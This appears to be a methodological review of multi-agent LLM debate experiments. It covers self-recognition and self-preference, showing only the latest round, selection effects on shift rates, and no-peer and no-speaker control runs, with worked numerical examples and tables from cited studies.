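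Newer results also disagree, largely because the tasks differ. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. In a yes-or-no version, most models scored below the 90% that a model would get by always saying no. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models did much better when choosing between two texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 reached about 80% or more on every dataset, against a chance level of 50%. With one text at a time, most models scored closer to chance.

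The 80% accuracy on the task with two texts is weak evidence about debates between two agents that share a model. A debate transcript resembles that task, but the accuracy is an average over texts from many different models. Llama 3.1 8B also scored significantly below 50% on several datasets. A model that is wrong this consistently can tell the texts apart but claims the wrong one as its own. In a debate, such an agent might anchor to its peer's answer because it believes the answer is its own.

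Even when answers are marked by author, an agent can lose track of which ones are its own. In one marked example from Choi and colleagues, a Llama-8B agent wrote "I mentioned that" before a claim about lymph nodes that its peer had made.

*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text across several tasks, while the base version did poorly. They also found a direction in the model's internal activations that they could use to make it believe or disbelieve that it had written a text. This suggests that a stronger test for open models would be to suppress the model's belief that it wrote an answer during an unmarked debate and see whether obstinacy changes.

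### Familiar text without recognition

An agent can favour its own response without recognising it, because the text is easy for it to predict. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five chat models were about each next token while reading responses to the same 20 prompts. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own responses. In a further comparison, the effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion. This reduction is equivalent to choosing among 10% to 33% fewer equally likely tokens.

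Models acting as judges also seem to give higher scores to text they find unsurprising, which is to say text with low perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues found this effect regardless of who had written the text, as *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports. But the link can be weak. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), one judge's preferences between Chinese and English answers correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation.

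Familiarity cannot fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only outputs in the quarter that each judge found most predictable. On a ratio where 1 means no self-preference, judges still scored 1.48 on coding tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), changing the stated author shifted the scores of identical texts, which were equally familiar under either label.

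It is less clear that models favour their own text when quality is equal. Yang and colleagues, also cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* itself found no detectable preference for a model's own writing. Chen and colleagues found that when strong judges preferred their own answers on tasks with checkable solutions, those answers were mostly right. An able agent debating a weaker model may likewise keep its answer because it is right.

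Studies that link recognition to preference are also hard to interpret. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference in cases of harmful self-preference. This could mean that judges recognise their text and then favour it, or that they claim whatever they already favour. For example, in 100 disagreements, the agent's own response might look better in 50 and the peer's in the other 50. An agent that always adopts the better-looking response and claims it as its own would keep its answer in the first 50, where it identifies its text correctly, and switch in the other 50, where it does not. Recognition and preference would then correlate perfectly even though the agent recognises its text no more often than chance.

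An agent's own response is still familiar to it when both agents run on the same model with the same instructions. But the other agent's response is equally familiar on average, because the two agents are interchangeable.

Different instructions probably change this, because a model's predictions depend on its system prompt. An agent instructed to act as a doctor should find a doctor's response more predictable, and that response will usually be its own. Tests with personas can therefore have a familiarity bias even if both agents run on the same model and neither recognises its own answer.

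### Countermeasures and their costs

| Countermeasure | Clue it removes | What can still give the author away | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the responses | Position | Wording, reasoning and the answer | Almost none, but references such as "Agent 1" in earlier text may become wrong |
| Paraphrase every response with a third model | Most of the wording | The choice of arguments and the answer | Twice as many calls with two agents, and possible changes to the arguments |
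| Show answers without reasoning | Wording and reasoning | The answer | Agents can no longer persuade each other |
| Swap in a response from another run that gives the same answer | Depends on which agent wrote it | The answer | Extra runs, especially for rare answers |

The experimenter must have all the responses paraphrased, since a single rewritten one would stand out. The third model may repair a faulty step or weaken a good argument, so the experimenter should at least check that each paraphrase still supports the same answer. The model may also write in a style more familiar to one agent than to the other. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* starts from the hypothesis that much smaller changes to the text can disrupt recognition, and such changes would be less likely to alter the arguments.

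Showing only the answers discards the most information. It is the right choice for studying how a bare answer influences agents, but not for learning whether they recognise a better argument. It does seem to keep agents from recognising their own answers by style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the judges rated selections that carried no stylistic cues, and their self-preference was not statistically significant after controlling for selection quality and judge severity.

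A swapped response that the same agent wrote in another run will contain the same persona traces and be just as familiar to it. A stateless agent should therefore behave, on average, as it did with the original, and a clear difference would suggest that some memory of Round 0 has leaked. To remove the persona traces, the experimenter needs a response from an agent with different instructions. If that agent gives the required answer only 5% of the time, getting a usable response will take 20 runs on average.

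After the other steps, the experimenter can measure how well an agent still recognises its own response by asking which one it wrote. This should be done in a separate call with the same system prompt and transcript, because an agent that has just chosen B may claim the response for B to be consistent. The agent should choose between the two responses, shown in random order, because a tendency to say no can distort yes-or-no answers. With 125 disagreements, an agent that guessed would score between about 41% and 59% in 95% of experiments, so a small test will miss weak recognition. A score near 50% also doesn't rule out an effect of familiarity. In an open model, the experimenter can check for that separately by computing how probable each response is under the agent's own prompt and testing whether the agent tends to side with the more probable one.

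## Showing only the latest round

If the software added each new round to the prompt, an agent with no memory and an unmarked transcript could still read every earlier response. Tang and colleagues prevent this with previous-round-only visibility, so that what an agent read in an early round can't directly cause a difference in a late one. Early responses can still have an indirect effect, because the agents wrote the latest responses after reading earlier ones.

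### What the next round depends on

Under the rule, the software builds each prompt from the question, the agent's system prompt and the latest responses. Write texts(t) for all the responses in round t, and treat the question and system prompts as fixed:

```
P( texts(t) | texts(0), texts(1), …, texts(t−1) )  =  P( texts(t) | texts(t−1) )
```

When agents see only the latest round, earlier responses don't help predict what they will write next once you know the latest ones. Mathematicians call this the Markov property. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) point out that their own experiment has this property. Groups of 25 agents discussed topics such as abortion and immigration for ten rounds.

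Because agents are shown only the latest round, an agent in Round 3 can't see that its peer argued for A in Round 0 and has since changed its mind.

The rule also stops prompts from growing. In the groups where every agent read every other, each prompt after the first round contained 25 responses of at most 128 tokens, for a total of up to 3,200 tokens. With full history, the tenth round would have needed nine times as many, up to 28,800. The length of the prompt could then have caused any change in behaviour found in that round.

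Finally, showing only the latest round means each agent's claim appears only once. If a peer argues for B in five rounds, a full transcript repeats the case for B five times, and the repetition may sway the agent even if the peer never adds a new reason. Repetition can also produce odd answers. In one test in *Silent Dissent* (2026), repeating every round verbatim led agents built on Qwen3.5-4B to answer "correct" or "identical" by Round 3.

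Summarising the earlier rounds is a possible compromise. One prompt in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) replaces their transcript with a short summary, written by a language model, that highlights where the agents agree and disagree. This keeps the prompt short, but the summary can repeat old arguments, and a line such as "most agents now favour B" may itself put pressure on agents to conform.

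### Earlier influence inside the latest texts

Even when agents see only the latest round, they can still learn what earlier responses said, because newer responses may repeat it. In one of the unmarked medical examples that Choi and colleagues print, an agent has to choose an antibiotic for a young woman with a cough. Its new response restates both opinions from the previous round, one for erythromycin and one for amoxicillin, before deciding. An agent that reads this response in the next round therefore sees both opinions from two rounds earlier.

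Mistakes can spread the same way. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) reports that wrong responses from the last round can lead agents away from correct reasoning, and argues mathematically that performance in the next round depends closely on the number of these responses. If Agent 1 adopts a faulty step from Agent 2 in Round 1, two responses may contain it in Round 2, and neither agent can see where it began.

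For the same reason, the Markov property holds for the full text of the responses but not for the answer letters alone. Suppose in each of two conversations, one agent's latest answer is A and the other's is B. In the first, the response for A gives a single reason. In the second, it explains that both agents originally chose B and then found a mistake. The letters are the same, but an agent reading the second transcript may be more likely to choose A. A researcher who records only letters could therefore find that Round 0 answers help predict Round 2 answers, and wrongly suspect a memory leak.

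### Only some disagreements survive

The shift rate covers only cases where the agents disagreed in the previous round. In Round 1, it covers all their initial disagreements. By Round 2, many of the questions on which an agent is easily swayed are no longer counted, because the agent has already been swayed.

In a hypothetical test, an agent disagrees with a peer on 1,000 questions, and the peer never changes its answers. For half of the questions, the agent has a 0.8 chance of switching to the peer's answer in any round, and for the other half it has a 0.2 chance. The agent never gives a third answer or switches back.

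| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where the chance is 0.8 | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| Disagreements where the chance is 0.2 | 500 | 400 | 320 |
| Shifts | 400 + 100 = 500 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 16 + 64 = 80 |
| Shift rate | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 | 160 / 500 = 0.32 | 80 / 340 = 0.235 |

The shift rate falls by more than half, and in later rounds it would approach 0.2. The agent's behaviour on each question never changes, but the falling rate makes it look more stubborn as the discussion goes on. Pooling the three rounds gives 740 / 1,840 = 0.40, so two laboratories could report different shift rates for the same agent just because one ran more rounds.

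Comparing two conditions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an assigned identity lowers the chance of switching from 0.8 to 0.6 on the first half of the questions and has no effect on the second half.

| Shift rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the identity | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.235 | 0.402 |
| With the identity | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.28 | 0.356 |
| Difference | −0.10 | +0.013 | +0.045 | −0.046 |

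The identity doesn't make the agent more willing to switch on any question, but from Round 2 on it appears to, because more of the easily swayed questions are still in dispute with the identity and these raise the average switch rate. Pooling all three rounds gives the right direction but less than half the effect's true size. This matters for MAC-Fairness because its shift rate covers transitions between successive rounds, not just the first exchange.

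### Three ways to compare rounds fairly

The simplest remedy is to analyse the step from Round 0 to Round 1 separately, as Choi and colleagues do in their main results. Agents haven't influenced one another before that step, so persuasion can't yet have removed any disagreements. The drawback is that the main result then excludes the later rounds.

A researcher can use the later rounds by running many conversations about each question, computing each question's shift rate in each round, and weighting all questions equally. In the example, the average would be 0.50 in all three rounds. But data soon run out for questions on which models switch easily. Of 100 conversations about a question with a 0.8 chance of switching, about 20 would still contain a disagreement in Round 2 and about four in Round 3. Conversations about the same question also differ, because those in which the peer happened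 to argue well are more likely to have already ended in agreement.

Restarting from fixed transcripts avoids both difficulties. The researcher saves the responses from one round and gives the same set to fresh agents in every condition, as many times as needed. This is easier when agents see only the previous round. If the prompts don't give the round number, an agent restarted from a saved Round 3 transcript receives the same prompt it would have received in the original conversation. With full history, the researcher would have to save and resend the whole conversation.

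Researchers can also use restarts to measure how much the latest texts reflect earlier influence. For a single question, they can collect Round 0 and Round 3 transcripts that contain the same two answers and show both kinds to fresh agents. If the agents choose answer A more often after reading the Round 3 transcripts, the difference must come from how the texts changed during the discussion. Some of that change may still be due to selection, because the Round 3 transcripts come only from conversations in which neither side had won.

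### Ten rounds with a solo control

Fadel and colleagues avoid the problem of surviving disagreements in another way, by measuring how widely opinions vary across all 25 agents, whether or not any two of them disagree. Their experiment is a good test of whether effects can build up when agents see only the latest round.

Each agent has a role, such as nurse or accountant, and an initial stance between "strongly against" and "strongly for". In every round it writes a stance label, a confidence score and two or three sentences of reasoning. The other agents see the reasoning and the writer's number, but not the role, stance label or confidence score. From the second round on, each agent reads its own previous reasoning and that of its neighbours. In one network its neighbours are all 24 other agents, and in the two sparser networks it has about six or seven.

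The other two restrictions, withholding memory and hiding authorship, do not apply. The prompt introduces the agent's own text with "This is what you said last round", and the system prompt repeats its initial stance in every round. Self-anchoring can therefore occur throughout.

The software generates the first round once for each combination of model, topic and random seed, and every condition starts from those same texts. In one condition, the solo run, the same agents continue for ten rounds but read only their own previous reasoning. A separate model, Gemma 2 9B, labels each agent's stance from its text. Its label matched a human annotator's 61.8% of the time and was within one step of it 92.5% of the time.

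In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less varied opinions than the same agents did alone. The groups lost between 70% and 86% of their variance on average, depending on the network, but the solo agents also lost an average of 44%. Without the solo run, a reader would have attributed that part of the loss to the discussion too. In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended up on the same side.

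Fadel and colleagues found that 62% to 69% of the groups' total fall in variance had happened by the second round, so they advise collecting agents' judgments before any interaction. But the solo agents' entire fall had also happened by then, and their variance barely changed afterwards. The table compares groups with solo agents, with second-round group figures calculated from the published percentages.

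| Condition | First round | Second round | Tenth round | Below solo in second round | Below solo in tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0.573 | 0.315 | 0.324 | | |
| Every agent reads all others | 0.573 | about 0.26 | 0.075 | about 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Small-world network | 0.573 | about 0.29 | 0.165 | about 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Two loosely linked blocks | 0.573 | about 0.25 | 0.097 | about 0.06 | 0.23 |

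In all three networks, roughly three quarters or more of the loss beyond what agents showed alone came after the second round. Most of the early loss also occurred when agents worked alone, perhaps partly because only the first-round prompt told them to match the strength of their wording to their stance. The early loss therefore isn't good evidence for the advice to collect judgments early, though that advice may still be sound.

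The later loss shows that peer influence can build up over many rounds even when agents can read only the last one. In the sparser networks, an argument could also reach agents that never read its author, because a neighbour had restated it. The evidence comes from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and from topics with no correct answer. The result doesn't depend much on Gemma's readings, since the groups also fell below the solo level in 98 of 108 runs when measured by the stances the agents declared themselves.

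The rule may even speed up convergence, because an argument that nobody repeats in one round disappears from the next unless an agent thinks of it again. For this reason, one of the strategies that Fadel and colleagues tested to preserve variety relaxes the rule. When a side has nearly vanished, the software shows an agent texts that its neighbours wrote for that side in the previous two rounds. With this strategy, the average variance in the tenth round was 0.226 instead of 0.113. The strategy also made agents answer twice with the arguments in different orders, and confronted unmoved agents with a devil's advocate, so the recalled texts may explain little of the difference. Fadel and colleagues did not include a run with full history, which would show whether the rule itself matters.

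### Does deference grow in the second round?

Choi and colleagues also found that identity bias seems to build up across rounds, in debates whose prompts contain only the previous round's responses. In an appendix, they compute the Identity Bias Coefficient, which measures how far labels move an agent towards its peer, for the first two rounds. The coefficient was higher in the second round, and they conclude that the bias compounds as agents build on responses it has already shaped.

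That may be right, but surviving disagreements could produce the same result. Suppose two agents read each other's responses to questions with two options. With labels, each agent switches with probability 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half, whichever answer it holds. A disagreement survives if both agents keep their answers or if both switch, because switching together only exchanges their answers.

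```
survival where the chance is 0.8:  0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68
survival where the chance is 0.5:  0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50

conformity in Round 1:  (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65
conformity in Round 2:  (0.68 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.5) / (0.68 + 0.50) = 0.673
```

The gap between conformity and obstinacy rises from 0.30 to 0.346, although the agents are no more deferential. Without labels, symmetry keeps the expected gap at zero in both rounds, so the coefficient rises by the same amount. If the peer's answer never changed, as in the earlier example, selection would lower conformity instead. Choi and colleagues used five agents with one peer each, and five agents can't all form pairs, so selection could have worked in either direction.

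By the second round, the labelled and unlabelled debates contain different texts, because the labels have already affected what the agents wrote. The second-round coefficient therefore mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the texts. Showing the same saved Round 1 responses with and without labels would separate the two effects.

Some changes in later rounds have little to do with peers. *Silent Dissent* describes free debates in which the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B's stated answers fell from 0.78 in Round 1 to 0.30 in Round 2. Of the 648 agents that were right in Round 1, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round, and only two adopted a peer's answer. The cause is unknown. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have blamed conformity, and one who looked only at the shift rate would have missed almost all of the drop.

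### Keeping history on purpose

Some experiments need a history because they are about its effects. Weng and colleagues included such tests in BenchForm, the benchmark behind their version of Asch's experiment. Besides questioning the model alone and after six wrong peers, they questioned it after six correct ones. Two further protocols add up to five earlier discussions of different questions:

- In the Trust protocol, the peers were right in every earlier discussion and are wrong about the current question.
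- In the Doubt protocol, the peers were wrong in every earlier discussion and are right about the current question.

Averaged over five models, the conformity rate was 23.5% with wrong peers and no history, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. The term "conformity rate" doesn't fit the Doubt figure, because the peers are right under Doubt, so a model that answers wrongly is moving away from them. A clearer comparison keeps the peers' current answers the same and changes only the history. The table gives this comparison using the published accuracy figures, in percent.

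| Model | Alone | Peers wrong, no history | Peers wrong, after being right | Peers right, no history | Peers right, after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.4 | 39.5 | 52.9 | 86.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6 | 63.4 | 40.1 | 70.1 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 69.1 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 85.2 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 | 84.9 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 44.0 |

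A record of right answers had no consistent effect. It made Llama 3 and GPT-4o more likely to adopt their peers' wrong answers, made little or no difference to the accuracy of Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, and coincided with higher accuracy for Gemma 2. A record of wrong answers lowered accuracy in all five models, by 26 to 63 percentage points. Every model then scored lower than it did alone, so the models seem to have avoided whatever unreliable peers chose rather than simply ignoring them.

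These models are old, and something other than doubt could explain the results. The history also includes answers that Weng and colleagues wrote in advance under the model's own name. In the printed examples, these answers are always correct, so the model appears to have agreed with its peers every time under Trust and disagreed every time under Doubt. A model that just continued this pattern would produce similar results without judging anyone's reliability. Leaving these answers out of the history would test this explanation.

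The number of earlier discussions mattered too, though the first had the largest effect. When its peers were wrong, Llama 3 70B abandoned 14.7% of its right answers with no history, 33.9% after one earlier discussion in which the peers had been right, and 44.4% after five. For GPT-4o, going from one discussion to five made almost no difference under Trust (37.7% and 37.9%) but raised the rate under Doubt from 17.8% to 26.6%. More discussions also make the prompt longer, and Weng and colleagues did not test a neutral history of the same length.

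*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) controls better for length by simulating a fixed number of past rounds. It varies the share of those rounds in which the peer agrees with the model, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. In the paper, "trust" means this agreement, so a peer that shared all of the model's mistakes would count as fully trustworthy. The design therefore measures the effect of rapport more than of reliability.

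### Questions the rule puts out of reach

An agent that sees only the latest round can't learn from experience that a peer is reliable, notice that a peer has changed sides three times, or reciprocate a concession that a peer made two rounds ago. A test with this rule therefore can't show whether trust grows during a discussion, whether agents discount inconsistent peers, or whether repeating a claim makes it more persuasive. It also can't show whether defending a position for several rounds makes an agent less likely to abandon it, since even a transcript with authorship marked would contain only the most recent defence.

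The experimenter can bring back part of the history as a controlled variable. For example, the prompt could state that a peer answered eight of the last ten questions correctly, while still showing only the latest round of the current discussion. Varying that score would measure how much an agent relies on a stated record. It would not show whether the agent could work out the record from a long transcript, which it would need to do to trust a peer in an ordinary debate.

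## Control runs: asking again without peers and removing the speaker

Withholding memory, hiding authorship and showing only the latest round all limit an agent's information about its own past or the earlier discussion. They all leave the peer's latest answer in the prompt, so they can't show how much change that answer caused. An agent that samples a new answer without any peer influence will sometimes match its peer too, so measuring the peer's effect requires another run without the peer's contribution.

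An experimenter can ask the question again without the peer's answer to measure how often the agent would have changed its own answer anyway. Another control keeps the peer's answer in the prompt but attributes it to nobody, as in "The answer is B". This measures how much of the effect depends on the presence of a speaker.

### Three conditions from one starting answer

Hao and colleagues ran the no-peer control on a large scale. Five GPT-4o agents separately answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of these had complete records, which gives 5,200 cases of one agent answering one question.

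Each agent then answered again in three separate calls. Every prompt contained the question, the agent's own Round 0 answer and a request to reconsider "based on the above information".

| Condition | What the prompt adds | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | Nothing | 36.98% |
| Peer answers | The options the other four agents chose | 46.85% |
| Peer reasoning | Those options and the four agents' reasoning | 50.56% |

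The three calls run in parallel from the same starting answer. If an agent had reconsidered alone and then read its peers' answers in the same conversation, the first step could have influenced the second.

Hao and colleagues sort the cases by what the agent did across the three calls.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Changed its answer without peers | 1,923 |
| Kept it without peers, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices | 960 |
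| Kept it in both of those calls, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 |
| Changed in some other way, such as to an answer no peer had given | 143 |
| Never changed | 1,687 |

They call the 960 cases strict conformity. The rate is 29.3% (960 / 3,277) of the cases in which the agent kept its answer without peers, but it would be 18.5% of all 5,200 cases. The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models.

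| Model | Cases | Changed without peers | Stable without peers | Strict conformity | Share of stable cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,200 | 37.0% | 3,277 | 960 | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 705 | 11.9% | 621 | 136 | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 1,685 | 74.1% | 437 | 169 | 38.7% | 10.0% |

Qwen3-Plus has the highest conformity rate among stable cases and the lowest among all cases. The higher rate covers only the quarter of cases in which Qwen3-Plus kept its answer when asked again without peers, and those cases are not typical of the model. The lower rate counts every unstable case as free of conformity, although peers may have influenced some of them too. Publishing the counts is safer than publishing either percentage alone.

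Strict conformity includes corrections as well as errors. Of GPT-4o's 960 cases, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Of the 1,811 stable agents that started with a wrong answer, 891 had no peer with the right one, so copying a peer couldn't have corrected them. Of the other 920, 38% adopted the right answer. Of the 1,466 stable agents that started with the right answer, 20% adopted a wrong one.

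Part of that gap arises because agents with the right answer more often had peers who agreed with them. These agents adopted a wrong answer 68.4% of the time when all their peers disagreed, compared with 6.3% when three of the four agreed. After adjusting for peer support, Hao and colleagues put beneficial adoption at 33.1% and harmful adoption at about 24.4%.

Debate also improved the group's accuracy no more than the control did. The agents' majority vote was right on 76.22% of all 4,900 questions in Round 0, and on 77.35% both after they read one another's reasoning and after they reconsidered alone. Reconsidering alone took far fewer tokens.

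### When peers prevent changes

Subtracting the rate of answer changes without peers from the rate with peers can misstate peer influence. For GPT-4o, the difference is 46.85% − 36.98%, or 9.87 percentage points. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07% of its answers without peers and 47.83% with them, a difference of −26.24 points. Taken literally, this means peers had a negative effect, even though 169 agents that were stable alone then adopted a peer's answer.

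Subtraction fails here because peers can prevent a change as well as cause one. An agent that doubts its answer may keep it after seeing that two others chose the same option. The counts for GPT-4o differ between the two runs in both directions.

| | Changed with peer answers | Kept with peer answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without peers | 1,342 | 581 | 1,923 |
| Kept without peers | 1,094 | 2,183 | 3,277 |
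| Total | 2,436 | 2,764 | 5,200 |

The two runs differed in 1,675 cases, 1,094 in one direction and 581 in the other, and the 9.87 points reflect only the net difference of 513. For Qwen3-Plus, the published percentages imply that about 1,248 agents changed their answers without peers and about 806 did so with peers. At least 169 of the 806 had kept their answers without peers, so at most 637 changed in both runs. At least 611 agents therefore changed their answers without peers but kept them with peers.

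Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing peer answers narrows the range of answers an unstable model gives. The wording of the request may also matter. Without peers, the only "above information" besides the question is the agent's own answer, so a request to reconsider may imply that the answer is wrong. With four peer answers in the prompt, the same request has a more obvious purpose. Running both conditions with a neutral "answer again" would test this explanation.

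Other models also change their answers less when they have peers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debates between three copies of a model with a "reflection" run, which used the same messages without the peers' responses. They recorded how many groups made no further changes after the first of twelve turns.

| Model | With peers | Without peers |
|---|---|---|
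| Qwen3.5-9B | 90% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 67% |

Debating agents probably stopped changing their answers because they soon agreed. On questions that had divided them at first, 94% to 99% of groups were unanimous by the twelfth turn, compared with about 36% of groups without communication. Because peers had brought the copies of Llama into agreement, someone who counted only the changes in later turns could wrongly conclude that peers make Llama more stubborn.

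It helps to count moves to the peer's answer instead of all changes. In the example below, an agent first answers A and its only peer first answers B. The percentages are invented, but the totals roughly match those for Qwen3-Plus.

| New answer | Without the peer | With the peer |
|---|---|---|
| A (kept) | 26% | 52% |
| B (the peer's answer) | 20% | 40% |
| C or D | 54% | 8% |

The change rate falls from 74% to 48%, while the shift rate, the share of answers that match the peer's, doubles. The peer effect is +20 points by shift rate and −26 by change rate. Both figures are correct, but only the shift rate measures movement towards the peer.

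### What one control call misses

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a single control call can miss genuine adoption. An agent that happens to change its answer in the control drops out of the count, even if its peers would have persuaded it.

The opposite error is possible too, because an agent that ignores its peers can still meet the definition of strict conformity by chance.

GPT-4o's counts support this concern. Of the 1,923 agents that changed their answer without peers, 1,342 (69.8%) also changed it when shown peer answers. Of the 3,277 that kept their answer without peers, 1,094 (33.4%) changed it when shown peer answers. If every case had the same chance of changing, the two percentages would be about equal, so the control call detects a lasting difference between cases. It doesn't establish that an agent that kept its answer once would keep it again.

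If each prompt always produces the same answer, seeing peer answers caused all 1,094 new changes and prevented 581 others. If answers vary randomly, chance accounts for part of both counts. It adds equally to both on average, so the difference of 513 is still a fair estimate of the net effect, but neither count reliably measures how many changes peer answers caused or prevented.

Some evidence suggests that luck isn't the main cause of strict conformity. On GPQA-Diamond, raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 made it change more answers when it answered alone. This added randomness should have produced more accidental matches, but the strict-conformity rate fell from 29.2% to 27.0%. However, a modest increase could have gone unnoticed because there were only about 300 stable cases at each temperature.

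Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the round's message, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in a debate, this early answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer without peers. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% against 35.4%) but large for Gemma-4-E4B (48.5% against 12.6%). These gaps suggest that changes in debate were not mostly the same noise as changes made alone, since that would have produced similar percentages.

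Repeating the control call would show how much noise remains. In an invented example, half the cases are shaky, with a 64% chance of changing on any call, and half are steady, with a 10% chance. The average chance of changing is 37%, as for GPT-4o, and peers have no effect. The experimenter keeps only the cases that were stable in every control call.

| Control calls | Cases that stay in the sample | Would change on the next call anyway |
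|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 25% |
| 2 | 47% | 17% |
| 3 | 39% | 13% |
| 5 | 30% | 11% |

A quarter of the agents judged stable after one control call would change their answer on the next call without any influence from peers. Some of them would switch to a peer's answer and be wrongly counted as conforming. Using five control calls removes most of this error but also discards 70% of the cases, including nearly all of those in which the agent was in doubt, where peers may matter most.

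A second control call is more useful as a stand-in for the call with peers. The experimenter counts how many of the agents that were stable in one control call give a peer's answer in the other, without ever having seen it. If 12% do, then 12 of the 29.3 points would have appeared without any peers. This requires one extra call per case.

With a larger budget, the experimenter can call each agent 20 times with peers and 20 times without, then compare how often it gives the peer's answer. This keeps the unstable cases and doesn't force each agent into a category. It also shows whether an agent went from 5% to 40% or from 45% to 80%. In a single case, a difference of less than about 30 points could be chance, but averaging over hundreds of cases gives a precise estimate.

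### The same wrong answer with no speaker

Removing the peer's argument also shortens the prompt, and extra text can affect an answer regardless of its content. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, controls for this by replacing the argument with neutral filler of the same length. In the study's debates on opinion questions, models switched options in only about 5% of turns. But Qwen3.8-27B endorsed its earlier statement less strongly after a disagreeing argument than after filler, an effect that counting switches would miss.

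Hu and Qu go further and remove the peer while keeping its answer. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Each model answered once, then answered again after receiving added text. This text usually contained six lines supporting X, the wrong option the model had considered most likely. The table gives the harmful revision rate, the share of initially right answers that became wrong.

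| Added text | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check the answer | 10.3% |
| An option that doesn't exist, such as E when the choices are A to D | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as "Please review the question carefully" | 19.7% |
| "Person 1: The answer is X", and so on for six people | 57.4% |
| "The answer is X" six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six named people, such as "Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is X" | 66.8% |
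| Six members of "a panel of expert professors" | 79.4% |

The expert panel's figure was 69.1 points above the 10.3% for double-checking, but only 12.9 of those points came from attributing the lines to experts. Without the no-speaker run, double-checking would be the natural comparison for the panel.

Lines naming an option that doesn't exist tested whether any line in the form of an answer would change the models' answers. They had less effect than the neutral reminders, so the models apparently needed a real option to switch to. The result didn't depend on exact repetition, since the rate stayed at 65.9% when each of the six lines was reworded. When the wrong option was picked at random, the rate was still 60.7%.

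Some of the effect may nevertheless be disruption. When the six unattributed lines asserted the right answer, models that had already given it abandoned it in 25.7% of cases, so they can't have been following the lines. But disruption doesn't seem to be the main cause. Across all harmful changes, the probability of the asserted wrong option rose from 0.06 to about 0.85 on average, so the models usually moved to the answer they had just read.

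Each model's first answer stayed in its prompt throughout, so these agents were not stateless. Self-anchoring could have made them keep that answer in every condition, and they might have switched more often without it. The models also answered without writing out their reasoning, which could make them easier to sway. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, step-by-step reasoning halved average conformity. A designer using stateless agents or reasoning models therefore needs to measure the no-speaker rate again.

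### Source effects and repeated text

Averages over six models hide how differently each responds to a source.

| Model | No speaker | Six numbered people | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0% | 48.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.1% | 42.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3% | 61.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 60.9% | 95.4% |

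Labels such as "Person 1" made Llama and Gemma more likely to abandon a right answer and the other four models less likely to do so. The expert panel made every model more likely to abandon a right answer, by 1.6 to 29.7 points. On questions where models had been less than 90% confident, putting "Expert" before each line added only 1.9 points, and the sentence introducing the panel added another 8.8.

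Models also abandon right answers when the lines aren't attributed to a person. Lines presented as a retrieved reference overturned 80.4% of right answers, about the same as the expert panel, and lines from a "corrupted log" still overturned 67.7%. In a smaller test with two models, labelling the lines an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. Hu and Qu infer that models respond to whether a text looks like evidence. That fits most of these results, but not the 52.0%, since a random string isn't evidence.

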